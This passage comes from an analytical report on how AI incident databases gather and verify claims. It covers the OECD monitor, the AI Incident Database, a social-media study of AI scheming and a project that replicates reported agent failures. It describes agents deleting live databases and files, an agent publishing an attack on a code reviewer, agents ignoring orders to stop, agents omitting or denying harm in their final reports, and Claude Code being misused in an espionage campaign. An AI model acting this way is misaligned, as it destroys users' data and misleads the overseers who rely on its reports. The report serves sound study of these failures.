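3. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title, a summary and other details, using three articles from different, highly ranked outlets.
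4. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The vote in the second step classifies the event that the articles describe, but it can't establish that the event took place. If five outlets had repeated the Swedish claim about an AI agent, all five articles could have counted toward "incident", although the claim came from the same unnamed people. The OECD states that it does not independently verify the articles, so its evidence threshold is in effect publication by an outlet it considers reputable.

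An entry from July 2026 shows how little the strength of the evidence affects the label. It covers a viral Reddit post claiming that a software company had laid off over 90% of its developers because Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 could do their work. The OECD publishes the monitor's AI-generated explanation with the entry. The explanation calls the information "unverified and anonymous" but still classifies it as an incident because the post links the model to job losses. The entry's title states the layoffs as fact. An editor of the AI Incident Database might also have accepted a lone post, but would have added "reportedly". The editor would also have had trouble answering the first question, since the entry doesn't identify the company.

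The models also make more obvious mistakes. A November entry in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers a warning by the police commissioner of Hyderabad. According to its summary, hackers are using AI agents in attacks that have caused "significant financial fraud", but the explanation below classifies the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm has occurred.

The OECD's monitor can count the same event more than once. It adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that it will probably misclassify later articles as a separate event. On November 10, the monitor listed Australia's decision to create an AI regulator as an incident because the decision followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. If the monitor had already recorded the breach, the new listing counted it twice. The AI Incident Database would attach the government's decision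 to the original record as a response.

The OECD's monitor writes its summaries when it adds an event, so later corrections are easy to miss. This may be why its PocketOS entry still describes "significant data loss" although Railway recovered the data.

The OECD's description of its method contains no error rate for the classification and no estimate of the share of duplicates. Even a low error rate could matter, because most AI news is not about incidents. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 daily events are incidents or hazards, and that the models catch all 20 but wrongly admit 1% of the other 980. They would admit about 30 events a day, a third of them false. The OECD could correct its count with the Rogan–Gladen formula if it first checked a sample of events by hand.

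People cannot yet report incidents to the monitor directly. In early December 2026 the OECD was still developing an open submission process based on its 29-criterion reporting framework. It also plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, which would give some entries much stronger evidence than a news article.

### Why the totals differ

*Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest AI Index, the annual report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), gives figures for both collections. The AI Incident Database had 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The OECD's monitor averaged 326 incidents a month over the six months to January 2026, when it reached a peak of 435. At that average, it would record about 3,900 a year. These figures leave out hazards.

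Part of the gap arises because the OECD's software reads news in many languages, while the AI Incident Database leans toward English-language media and depends on a few people. Its website names two incident editors, and its leaderboard credits Atherton with 902 new incidents and the next named contributor with 93. If Atherton stopped contributing for a year, that year's count would probably fall sharply, regardless of how often AI systems failed.

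The two databases also differ in what they cover. In July the OECD's monitor classed a security flaw in six AI coding assistants as an incident, although the entry includes no attack that used it. In November it did the same with a survey that found employers had asked some workers replaced by AI to come back. The AI Incident Database would normally treat both as issues, the first because nobody had exploited the flaw and the second because a survey percentage doesn't identify a particular event. The AI Incident Database has a broader rule on near misses, but that rule evidently adds far fewer entries than these other differences remove.

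Neither total is final. The AI Incident Database normally dates an incident by when it happened, and its editors keep adding old ones. At least 37 of the records that Atherton lists for May to July 2026 are dated 2025. The AI Index had already published its figure by then, so these additions alone would raise the 2025 total by about 10%, to 399. Six of the 37 come from Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a country.

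The OECD's running total, which includes hazards, has grown very unevenly. The table compares four copies of the monitor's page, including one from the OECD with entries up to mid-September.

| Date of latest entry (2026) | Total incidents and hazards | Average added per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | 16,299 | – |
| September 16 | 17,048 | 11 |
| October 4 | 18,100 | 58 |
| November 10 | 18,935 | 23 |

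The news alone is unlikely to explain a fivefold jump in September. The OECD changed its classification method in November 2024 and has been reprocessing older events with the new method, which could add entries in batches. Its methods page gives two different averages, about 10 and about 30 a day, and the overall pace from July to November was 21 a day.

### How others use the counts

Stanford HAI's chapter uses the AI Incident Database as its primary source, citing its reliability and stable records. The chapter also mentions that the database's manual process is slow, that its coverage skews toward English and prominent cases, and that its data for past years is continually revised. Stanford HAI's web page summarizing the chapter includes the rise from 233 to 362 incidents in its first finding but gives none of these limitations beside it.

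Our World in Data (2026), a widely used statistics site, takes its series from the AI Index, so the same rise in both is not independent evidence. The database's own definition of an incident begins with "alleged harm", but Our World in Data describes the series as the number of reported incidents in which AI systems "caused or nearly caused harm", without the word "alleged". An earlier version of the chart, *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025), does carry a note about revisions.

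In *TIME*, Booth (2026) cites the database's growing totals right after writing that AI's potential to cause harm has become clearer. The totals are accurate counts of what editors recorded, but they are much weaker evidence of growing danger. Atherton and McGregor advise against presenting them as comparative safety rates without a sound measure of exposure and an account of the gaps in coverage. The count for 2025 was 55% higher than for 2024, but if AI use also grew by 55%, the number of recorded incidents per use did not change.

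Stanford HAI notes that both collections show a sharp increase. Their agreement is less persuasive because they draw on the same press, so growing interest in AI among journalists would raise both counts. The OECD has tried to adjust for this by measuring incidents as a share of all AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk by its team, reports that the number of incidents is rising but their share is stable. According to the monitor's own page, the share has fallen. On its *AI Incidents* page, however, the OECD tells policymakers that the available data show "an exponential increase".

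The share of news is also an imperfect correction. It removes the effect of journalists writing more about AI in general, but if they publish twice as many stories about AI companies' stock prices, the share of incidents falls even if AI is no safer. Media attention also shifts between topics. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, and finds that some are gaining coverage relative to others. A change in the mix of entries may therefore reflect what editors find newsworthy.

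Stanford HAI's chapter contains one measure that does not depend on the press, a survey of organizations conducted with the consulting firm McKinsey. The share that reported any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Affected organizations seem to have had more incidents each. However, they could report only the failures they had noticed, and they may also have been using AI more.

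## Three disputed claims about AI harm

A database of news reports is only as accurate as those reports, which can contain errors that arose long before an editor saw them. Three widely repeated claims about AI show how. In the first, reporters mistook a speaker's anecdote for a real test. The second was a statistic based on a very loose definition of AI involvement. The third was a company's account of its own data, which may well be right but which outsiders couldn't check.

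### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a defense conference in London held by the Royal Aeronautical Society, a professional body for aviation. According to Robinson and Bridgewater's write-up for the society, *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, Hamilton described a simulated test in which an AI-controlled drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In the test he described, the drone killed the operator because these refusals kept it from earning points. When its trainers penalized that, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

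An editor would have had good reason to trust this account, because Hamilton was a named official describing his own organization's work, and the write-up quoted him as saying, "We were training it in simulation."

The following reports all went back to one talk. On June 1 The Guardian (2023) reported "a virtual test staged by the US military" and attributed the account to an official. TweakTown's less careful title, *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise*, made a simulated death sound real. SeeCheck's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* reported that Serbia's public broadcaster ran the story on June 2 and found that many outlets never passed on the later clarification.

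Vice quickly corrected its story and logged the changes. At 8:37 p.m. on June 1, its editors put quotation marks around "kills" and stressed that nobody had died. They added the Air Force's denial at 12:55 a.m. and, at 7:30 a.m., a statement that Hamilton "misspoke" and had meant a thought experiment from outside the military. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* has a corrected headline, but its opening paragraph still describes a simulated test.

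The two official explanations don't quite agree. Hamilton accepted that he had misspoken, while an Air Force spokesperson, quoted in Air Force Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, thought people had taken the comments out of context. The Air Force also had an interest in denying the story. Full Fact acknowledges in *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* (2023) that outsiders can't verify which simulations the Air Force has run, and it couldn't find out where the thought experiment came from. But the only source had withdrawn the claim, so no evidence for it remained. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation*, was still rebutting an Instagram version on June 5.

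The story seems to have no record in the AI Incident Database. The database's roundup for May and June 2023, by Schwartz and Lam, doesn't include it among the 18 new incidents. Its absence doesn't necessarily mean that the editors doubted Hamilton, because even if the test had taken place, nobody would have been hurt, and the story would have fitted better as an "issue", the database's word for a hazard. The editors haven't always applied this distinction strictly, though. The database has an incident record for a Taser-armed drone that the company Axon had only proposed, and the record lists students among those harmed. In a note, an editor suggests reviewing it for reclassification as an issue.

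### The 80% ransomware figure

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (2025), Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware attacks, or 80.83%, to criminal groups that used AI. Two of the four authors were in a cybersecurity research group at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

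The problem was the paper's method for deciding whether AI had played a part in the attacks, which were not themselves in dispute. Its total of 2,272 is the sum of all the attacks it lists for eight groups in 2024. The total includes every listed attack by a group classed as using AI, with no check on whether AI contributed to that attack.

The evidence about the groups was also thin. The paper cites one source for each of the eight, and only two of those sources mention AI in their titles. One warns that the group Akira was "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", which can't show that AI was behind the 314 Akira attacks the paper counted for 2024. The other describes the group FunkSec as AI-powered. Counting only FunkSec's 74 attacks would have given a figure under 3%.

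The 80.83% also appears to be a share of ten groups' attacks, not of all ransomware attacks. A later table in the paper, headed "Top 10 AI Associated Ransomware Threat Actors", lists the same eight groups plus Play and Medusa, and the ten groups' attacks for 2024 add up to exactly 2,811, the total behind the percentage. If all ten groups counted as using AI, as that table's heading suggests, the share would be 100%.

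Elsewhere the authors use the term even more loosely. They cite the 2017 WannaCry and NotPetya outbreaks as examples of AI-powered attacks, and they say the older programs Emotet and Ryuk have "AI-like features". Almost any automated software could qualify on that basis.

The claim also became stronger as people repeated it. The body of the paper attributed the attacks to "threat actors utilizing AI", which could include a group that had used a chatbot once to edit an email. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan's *Newsletter #59* (2025) described 80% of attacks as "now powered by AI". Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, wrote that the statistic "isn't theoretical", and Rosenquist (2025) repeated it in a blog post that referred readers to the paper.

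Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who monitors many of these groups, objected that the paper described almost every major group as using AI "without any evidence". *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware* quotes him and another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, who burst out laughing at the title. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* reported that MIT Sloan withdrew the paper because of the criticism. According to Techzine, the school also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title.

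Beaumont's evidence also has limits. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* quotes him pointing out that companies that respond to attacks still find attackers getting in through familiar routes, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices. That is good evidence against a new kind of AI ransomware, but weaker evidence that criminals aren't using chatbots to write their code or ransom notes, since that might leave no trace. The share of attacks involving AI is unknown.

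The AI Incident Database would not have recorded the 80% figure, because an entry must describe a specific event. The authors' way of counting could have done much more damage to the database. If editors had accepted it and made a record for each of the 2,272 attacks, the 2024 total would have risen from 233 to 2,505. Checking that each attack had happened would not have exposed the mistake.

### Anthropic's report on an espionage campaign

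The last claim comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published on November 13, 2025. The company reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002, had used Claude Code against about 30 organizations and broken into a handful of them. It estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the tactical work. Anthropic said it had detected the campaign in mid-September, banned the accounts, notified affected organizations and worked with the authorities.

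Anthropic disclosed much less about its evidence. It named no victims and didn't explain how it had linked the group to the Chinese government. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in that link in a shorter post but stated it as fact in the full report.

The 80–90% estimate is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, but didn't define a unit of work. The company acknowledged that it could see only how the group used Claude. Suppose it saw 100 hours of work, 85 of them done by AI, and the attackers spent another 100 hours on planning and other tools. The AI's share of the whole campaign would then be 42.5%.

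According to the report, Claude often overstated its results to the attackers and sometimes made them up. A log in which Claude claimed a successful theft would therefore not prove that the theft had occurred. Anthropic said that its investigation had validated the successful intrusions, but did not explain how.

Anthropic corrected one error the day after the shorter post appeared, changing the attack's peak from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". The full report gave the slower speed, so a careful reader could have noticed the contradiction. Comparing the documents would not have exposed a mistake that appeared in both.

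Fortune (2025) attributed the 80–90% figure to Anthropic. Some retellings made the opposite error to the one in the drone story. Paganini (2025), in *AI attack agents are accelerators, not autonomous weapons*, described the work as "simulated operations", although Anthropic had reported attacks on real organizations.

Security researchers mainly objected that nobody else could check the account. Reports of this kind usually include *indicators of compromise*, technical traces such as network addresses that other organizations can look for in their own systems. Anthropic published none. Beaumont criticized the omission in BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025). The outlet's requests for technical information went unanswered. The Stack noted that Anthropic hadn't named any of the publicly available tools it said the attackers had used.

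A summary of an online debate titled *Anthropic's paper smells like bullshit* includes the reply that state-backed groups change their infrastructure so quickly that indicators soon go out of date. This is a reasonable point about blocking the next attack, but it doesn't answer the complaint about verification, because an organization could still search its old logs for an address the attackers no longer use.

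Other critics doubted that AI could have worked with so little help. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* covers the disagreement about autonomy. In an Ars Technica article filed in the AI Incident Database, researchers compared AI's contribution to that of hacking tools that had existed for decades. This objection is weaker now, because AI models from several companies broke into real systems during tests in the summer of 2026. Those break-ins make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they aren't evidence about GTG-1002.

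Later publications have not added much direct support either. MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalog of attackers' behavior, has an entry for the "Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign". Its details closely match Anthropic's, so it looks like another retelling, and it describes the group only as a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that many other attackers now work in a similar way. It also provides indicators of compromise and, for a Russian group, cites a Microsoft report on the same method of theft. This largely meets the critics' demand in the newer cases, but the paper offers no second source for the 2025 campaign, which Anthropic now calls "suspected state-sponsored".

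The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1263* describes the campaign in hedged language, with "reportedly" in the title and "purported" and "allegedly" in the description. The record has 34 reports attached, but that number does not measure corroboration because it includes the skeptical articles from BleepingComputer and Ars Technica.

### What each source stood to gain

These people's interests could have affected what they said even if they all acted in good faith. Hamilton was urging the audience to take AI ethics seriously, and a story about a drone killing its operator is more persuasive when told as something that happened than as a hypothetical. Safe Security could expect more business if companies feared AI-driven attacks, and the paper it co-wrote recommended AI-powered defenses. A striking number also brings a research group publicity.

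Anthropic had reasons both to exaggerate the attack and to play it down. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some researchers suspected marketing, since Anthropic's report made Claude look highly capable. Anthropic also used the report to argue that defenders need such models, and as a company that favors AI safeguards, it could hope to influence policy. But it was also admitting that criminals had got past its safeguards, which could damage its reputation and expose it to liability. That makes the admission of misuse more believable than the claims that the attack was the first of its kind and that AI did 80–90% of the work. Fear of liability could also have led the company to say little about the victims.

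The people who rejected the claims also had interests. The Air Force wanted to avoid embarrassment, and a security researcher can gain an audience by debunking a famous institution. Their objections still need to be supported by evidence, as Beaumont's largely were in the ransomware case.

### Which rule would have worked

The table applies five possible evidence thresholds to the claims as they stood when they were first published.

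| What the register requires | Drone story | Ransomware figure | Espionage report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named, expert source | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| Coverage by several outlets | Admit | Admit | Admit |
| A description of what AI did in each event | Admit | Reject | Admit |
| A source with records of what the AI did | Reject | Reject | Admit |
| An independent second source | Reject | Reject | Reject |

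Requiring an independent second source would have kept out both false claims, but it would also have kept out Anthropic's report and probably most other cases in which only the AI company can see the evidence. Requiring a source with records works better here. An editor could have asked Hamilton for the test's date and the system's name, and he would have had to admit that there was no test. Siegel and colleagues had lists of attacks but no records of AI use in those attacks, while Anthropic had the accounts and the requests.

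This rule depends on trusting whoever holds the records. Under it, a register would accept a false statement from an AI company that claimed to have logs and reject a true one from a victim who had none. The register could reduce the risk of accepting false statements by recording each part of a company's account separately. Suppose an editor is 95% sure that attackers misused Claude, 75% sure that the Chinese state sponsored them and 50% sure that AI did at least 80% of the work. All three statements would pass the warning list's threshold of 0.2, but only the first would pass the enforcement file's 0.8. The organizations that Anthropic notified could raise the editor's confidence in the other two by publishing what they found in their own logs.

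## Incidents collected from social media and web searches

Anyone who uses an AI agent can keep a record of what it did by taking a screenshot of the exchange. Many people post these screenshots, but few of the posts become news. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) collected such posts from X, formerly Twitter, for *Scheming in the wild*. They were looking for *scheming*, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals that differ from those of its users or developers. They also counted behavior that was only covert, or only contrary to what people wanted, such as an agent openly ignoring an order to stop.

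They found 698 incidents between October 12, 2025, and March 12, 2026. The AI Incident Database had only a small fraction of them. The last month had 4.9 times as many incidents as the first, but only 1.7 times as many posts discussing the subject.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The paper started with 3,391,950 posts found by searching for an AI term, a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and either an image or a link to a shared chat. A cheap language model then discarded 94.6% of them. It was told to keep borderline cases, so the remaining 183,420 posts, which the abstract calls "transcripts", include a lot of noise.

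A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the text and images of each remaining post and scored it from 0 to 9. In outline, the scale is:

- **0–2:** irrelevant, an ordinary error, or a claim with no evidence
- **3–4:** some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible
- **5:** clear evidence that points more toward scheming-related behavior than an ordinary error, but the evidence is partial, the behavior is minor or the post's credibility is in some doubt
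- **6:** strong evidence of behavior that is limited in scope or severity
- **7–9:** strong evidence of increasingly serious, strategic or covert behavior

The cutoff was 5, and 895 posts reached it. Software then grouped posts about the same event, and the team checked the larger groups. One story, about an agent that deleted a Meta safety director's emails, accounted for 112 posts.

The total depends heavily on the cutoff. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, so a cutoff of 6 would have left 182, and a cutoff of 7 only 30. The scale also combines strength of evidence with severity. A post can score 5 because its evidence is partial, or because it thoroughly documents something minor. Raising the cutoff would remove both weak claims and well-documented minor failures. The model scored harm separately, but gave no separate score for evidence.

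Some events appear more than once. The dataset counts a group of five posts about the coding platform Replit as five separate incidents. The study describes one post as a later report of a database deletion already covered by another in the group, and one as a follow-up to a codebase wipe that was also in the group. A further post was a round-up of failures by several agents. The database deletion matches the one from July 2025, three months before the study period began. The monthly counts evidently depend on when people posted, which can be long after the event.

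### What the human reviewers checked

Two experts scored 52 posts using the same scale. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.77 with the experts' consensus, the highest of nine models, and it gave nearly the same scores when it rated the posts three times.

This is good evidence that the model reads posts much as an expert would, but weak evidence that the 698 incidents happened, because the experts also had only the posts to go on. The 52 posts were also not a random sample, because they were chosen to include examples of each behavior.

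Even a very small error rate matters because so few posts qualified. If the model wrongly passed just 0.25% of the 183,420 posts, about 460 of the 895 that qualified would be false positives. A sample of 52 posts is too small to measure such a low error rate. Even if the model had made no mistakes on those posts, its true error rate could still have been 5%. The 52 scores therefore can't be used to correct the count with the Rogan–Gladen formula.

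### Four ways a post can mislead

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways in which a post could be misleading, and put a safeguard against each into the model's instructions.

| Possible problem | Safeguard | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Someone doctored the screenshot | Mark down advertising, scams, memes and jokes, and judge whether the evidence is plausible | A careful fake is plausible and doesn't look like a joke |
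| The user lied or exaggerated about the context | Mark down unclear context, and choose the lower score when unsure | The user may have cropped out the instruction that caused the behavior |
| The AI made an ordinary mistake | Assume a mistake when in doubt | A mistake and a hidden goal can lead to the same action |
| The behavior came from an experiment | Label experiments and leave them out of the count | The post may not mention the experiment, and the authors call the labeling imperfect |

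All four safeguards rely on a model that is given only the post, so they can reduce the number of false reports admitted but cannot corroborate any of them. The paper acknowledges that some incidents may be inauthentic and suggests contacting the people who posted them if a use requires more certainty. It compares its data to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, which accepts patients' reports of reactions to medicines without being able to confirm each one.

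A link to a shared chat is better evidence than a screenshot because, according to the paper, nobody can doctor it. But agents that work outside a chat window don't produce these links, so a screenshot is the only evidence of many file and database deletions.

The highest-scoring incident, with 8 points, had much better support. An agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used software library, and a volunteer named Scott Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then published a blog post attacking him. Shambaugh wrote his own account, and the agent's owner later released the agent's instructions, which did not explicitly call for an attack. The owner had an interest in showing that the agent had acted on its own, but anyone could read the blog post.

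### Could false posts explain the rise?

In the first month, 31,159 posts passed the first screening and yielded 65 incidents. In the last month, 53,449 posts passed and yielded 319. If incidents had grown only in proportion to posts, the last month would have had about 112, so more talk about misbehaving AI can't by itself explain the other 207.

However, the comparison doesn't rule out a rise in false or attention-seeking posts. If each of the 207 extra incidents came from one convincing fake or exaggerated post, removing those posts would leave 53,242 that passed the first screening in the last month, and the number of posts would still have grown 1.7-fold. The total includes so many jokes and vague complaints that 207 more convincing fakes would hardly change it.

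Incidents still rose significantly in a regression that adjusts for the number of posts about scheming and the number of negative posts about AI, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the adjustment uses the same kind of totals, so it can't detect a change in the honesty of the few posts that score 5 or more.

There are also innocent explanations. During the study period, companies released several agents that were more capable than earlier ones, and people probably used agents more. The paper lists both as possible causes, along with changes in what people choose to report, but it has no figure for how much people used agents.

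They could test for fakes with data they already have. The model labeled the type of evidence in each post, so they could check whether incidents with shared chat links grew as fast as those with screenshots. A better test would be to ask a random sample of posters from each month for their logs, which would show whether the share of true posts had changed.

### Moltbook and its human authors

Even an authentic post by an AI agent can mislead readers about what the agent did on its own. Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened on January 28, 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to have founded a religion, debated their own consciousness and declared humanity obsolete. Screenshots spread around the world, and many people took them as signs that machines were developing wills of their own.

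Much of the activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, turned out to involve people. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) summarizes the early investigations. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts ran the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. The news outlet 404 Media found a security hole that let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots either came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that didn't exist on the site.

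Li then tried to use timing to distinguish human-prompted posts from autonomous ones. Moltbook's agents typically ran on a fixed schedule, once every four hours or more, while a person could prompt an agent at any time. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. If the gaps average four hours with a standard deviation of one hour, the result is 0.25. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between. Li also traced six viral themes to the accounts that started them, and none of those accounts was clearly autonomous.

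Timing is indirect evidence, though. An agent could post irregularly because its server was unreliable. More than 80% of the agents in the data had also posted too little to classify. Li looked for promotional language and similar signs of human influence, but found no association between these signs and timing. The best support for using timing comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. This suggests that their owners were paying attention, but not necessarily dictating posts.

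Regular timing doesn't prove independence either. *When Agents Talk (2026)* describes how owners write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. If an owner told an agent to despise humanity, the agent could post contempt for humanity every four hours and count as autonomous in Li's test. Esteban Ponce de León of DFR Lab, quoted in RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026), says this breaks the "attribution chain". People read the output as the AI's own behavior, and the person who programmed the agent can deny responsibility.

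If an owner sets up an agent to defraud people, the AI Incident Database could record the fraud, as it does with cloned-voice scams. But the record would be wrong if it described the agent as acting against its owner's wishes. The scoring instructions in *Scheming in the wild* exclude extended role-play about consciousness or "breaking free", which would remove many Moltbook stories because of their subject. They would be less likely to exclude a post from an owner who secretly told an agent to delete files, then shared a screenshot and pretended to be horrified. An editor would need the agent's instructions and the full session to rule out that kind of staging.

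### Checking incidents against their sources

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026), from Texas A&M University, presents ROGUE-AI, a system in which AI agents search the web for incidents. To find better evidence than the original post or headline, the agents compare each incident with the most detailed source they can open, such as a company's own analysis, a security advisory or the victim's account.

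The system collected 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The check confirmed 168 as recorded and led to corrections in 76, usually to a number, a date or the name of a model. The best source contradicted the event described in 2 records, and 7 remained unconfirmed. Nearly a third of the records therefore contained an error.

In February 2026, an agent that controlled a cryptocurrency wallet sent a stranger far more than the stranger had asked for. Shaffer Shane and colleagues put the transfer at about $270,000 and describe the agent as a victim of manipulation. Wang and colleagues put it at $441,000 and attribute it to a mix-up of units. An editor could be confident that the transfer happened but unsure of its size and cause.

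One of the two contradicted records was about the Swedish reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. Wang and colleagues cite Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* as an example of a headline that blamed an agent for a human mistake. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026) called the AI claims "disputed" on the first day of reports. Less than two days after the first reports, Prada (2026) reported in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* that TV4 blamed human error.

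The loss was also smaller than it first seemed. Örn had reported that nobody could restore the project, but Priestley quotes TV4's program director as saying the raw footage had survived. A two-day wait before creating a record would have kept the mistake about AI out of a register, but it would also have delayed the register's warnings.

"Confirmed" in ROGUE-AI means the record matches its best source, which can still be wrong or biased. A victim may misunderstand what an agent did, and a company may prefer to blame an employee. Of the 199 incidents that qualified for replication, 29 relied on news reports alone.

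The collection also offers some support for the rise that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found. Qualifying incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in all of 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026. Source checks should have removed many crude fakes, but growing press interest would also raise the count, and recent stories may be easier to find.

### How ROGUE-AI rebuilds an incident

Wang and colleagues next tried to reproduce the incidents. An incident qualified if it had passed the source check, if an action the agent chose had caused the harm, and if reproducing it didn't require training a model. They sorted the 199 qualifying incidents into 38 classes by setting and cause, then picked the one or two with the strongest evidence from each class, so their results describe unusually well-documented cases. They ranked a company's own post-mortem as the strongest evidence and news reports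 as the weakest. They broke ties by choosing actual harm over demonstrations, then newer incidents over older ones. They selected 56 incidents this way and rebuilt 55. They then added others from the same classes, for a total of 108 replications of 96 incidents.

Most replications have at least two versions, all run offline with invented data. One version contains the hazard blamed in the incident report, and a control is meant to be identical except that it lacks the hazard. For the Replit deletion, an agent had to fix a fault in a small application. In one version, the application's tests used the live database, so running them erased its records, while in the control they used a temporary database. A program then checked whether the records remained, so nobody had to rely on the agent's account.

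Five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek ran each version, usually three times. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of control runs. At least one run caused harm in 57 of the 108 replications.

The team then investigated the other 51. Older or weaker models reproduced 23 of them without changes. Another 16 worked after adjustments, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the report. This brought the total to 96, or 89%. The bar for inclusion in that total is low, because one harmful run by any model is enough. Only 32 replications showed a statistically clear difference between the hazard and the control in the main runs.

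The result also depends on which model builds the replication. When another model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the two sets agreed in only 6 cases on whether the incident repeated. Reports leave gaps that each builder has to fill.

### What a successful replication proves

A successful replication is good evidence that an AI system can behave as the report describes, and the control shows whether the hazard blamed for the failure makes a difference. The replication can refute a claim that such a failure is impossible. Engineers can also use it to test a fix, even if the original story was inaccurate.

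Reproducing a reported failure can't prove that the original event took place. Somebody could put a finished season of a television show on a server, give an agent an unclear cleanup task and run it until it deleted the season. The experiment might well succeed, but it wouldn't contradict TV4's finding that a person deleted *The Challenge Sverige*.

Suppose, for example, that 89% of true reports can be reproduced, and so can 80% of false but plausible ones. A successful replication then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 (0.89/0.80), so an editor who was 50% sure of a report should become 53% sure. The 80% is hypothetical because Wang and colleagues rebuilt only incidents that had passed their source check. They could estimate the real figure by also rebuilding stories known to be false, starting with the Swedish one.

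The replications help show how far to trust an agent's own words. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna did the same in 18 of 49. In several incidents in *Scheming in the wild*, an agent "admits" to a motive, such as wanting to remain in control. Such a confession deserves little weight when agents so often misreport even what they did. A screenshot of the action and its result is much better evidence.

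### Why a failed replication doesn't refute a report

Replit's chief executive confirmed that the company's agent had deleted a live database. When Wang and colleagues tested five models on a reconstruction of the incident, about half of the runs erased the records, but GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in any of its 60 runs. If they had tested only that model, they would have failed to reproduce a confirmed incident.

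An attempt to reproduce an incident can fail because the system has changed. Reports rarely name the exact model and version, and companies often update their products. The 23 incidents that only older or weaker models reproduced may be mistakes that newer models no longer make.

The rebuilt situation can also omit something that contributed to the failure. Twelve replications never worked, and seven of those involved destructive actions or cloud systems. Their reports described the harmful command but little of the preceding conversation, which may have led the agent to issue it.

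A model can also respond differently to the same task from one run to the next. Suppose an agent causes a certain failure in 1% of sessions. A tester who ran the task 15 times would have an 86% chance (0.99¹⁵) of never seeing the failure, yet a product with 10,000 such sessions a day would have about 100 failures daily. The tester would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Wang and colleagues therefore treat 15 harmless runs as showing only that the harm rate in their version is probably below about 20%.

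Each replication cost an average of $3.28, including building it, so more runs would be affordable, but they can't make up for missing context. With the invented figures above, a failed replication would lower an editor's confidence from 50% to 35%, which is still high enough for the warning list.

The cause of an AI failure can remain disputed, as with a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business. Shaffer Shane and colleagues attribute the outage to a decision by Kiro, an AI coding tool, to delete and recreate an environment. Amazon blames misconfigured access controls, according to coverage that Wang and colleagues cite. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed the situation, GPT-5.6-luna didn't delete the environment in any of 30 runs. This is only weak support for Amazon's account, because the runs used a different model and a reconstructed situation. Amazon's logs from the day would be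 much stronger evidence for either account.

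## Software vulnerability records

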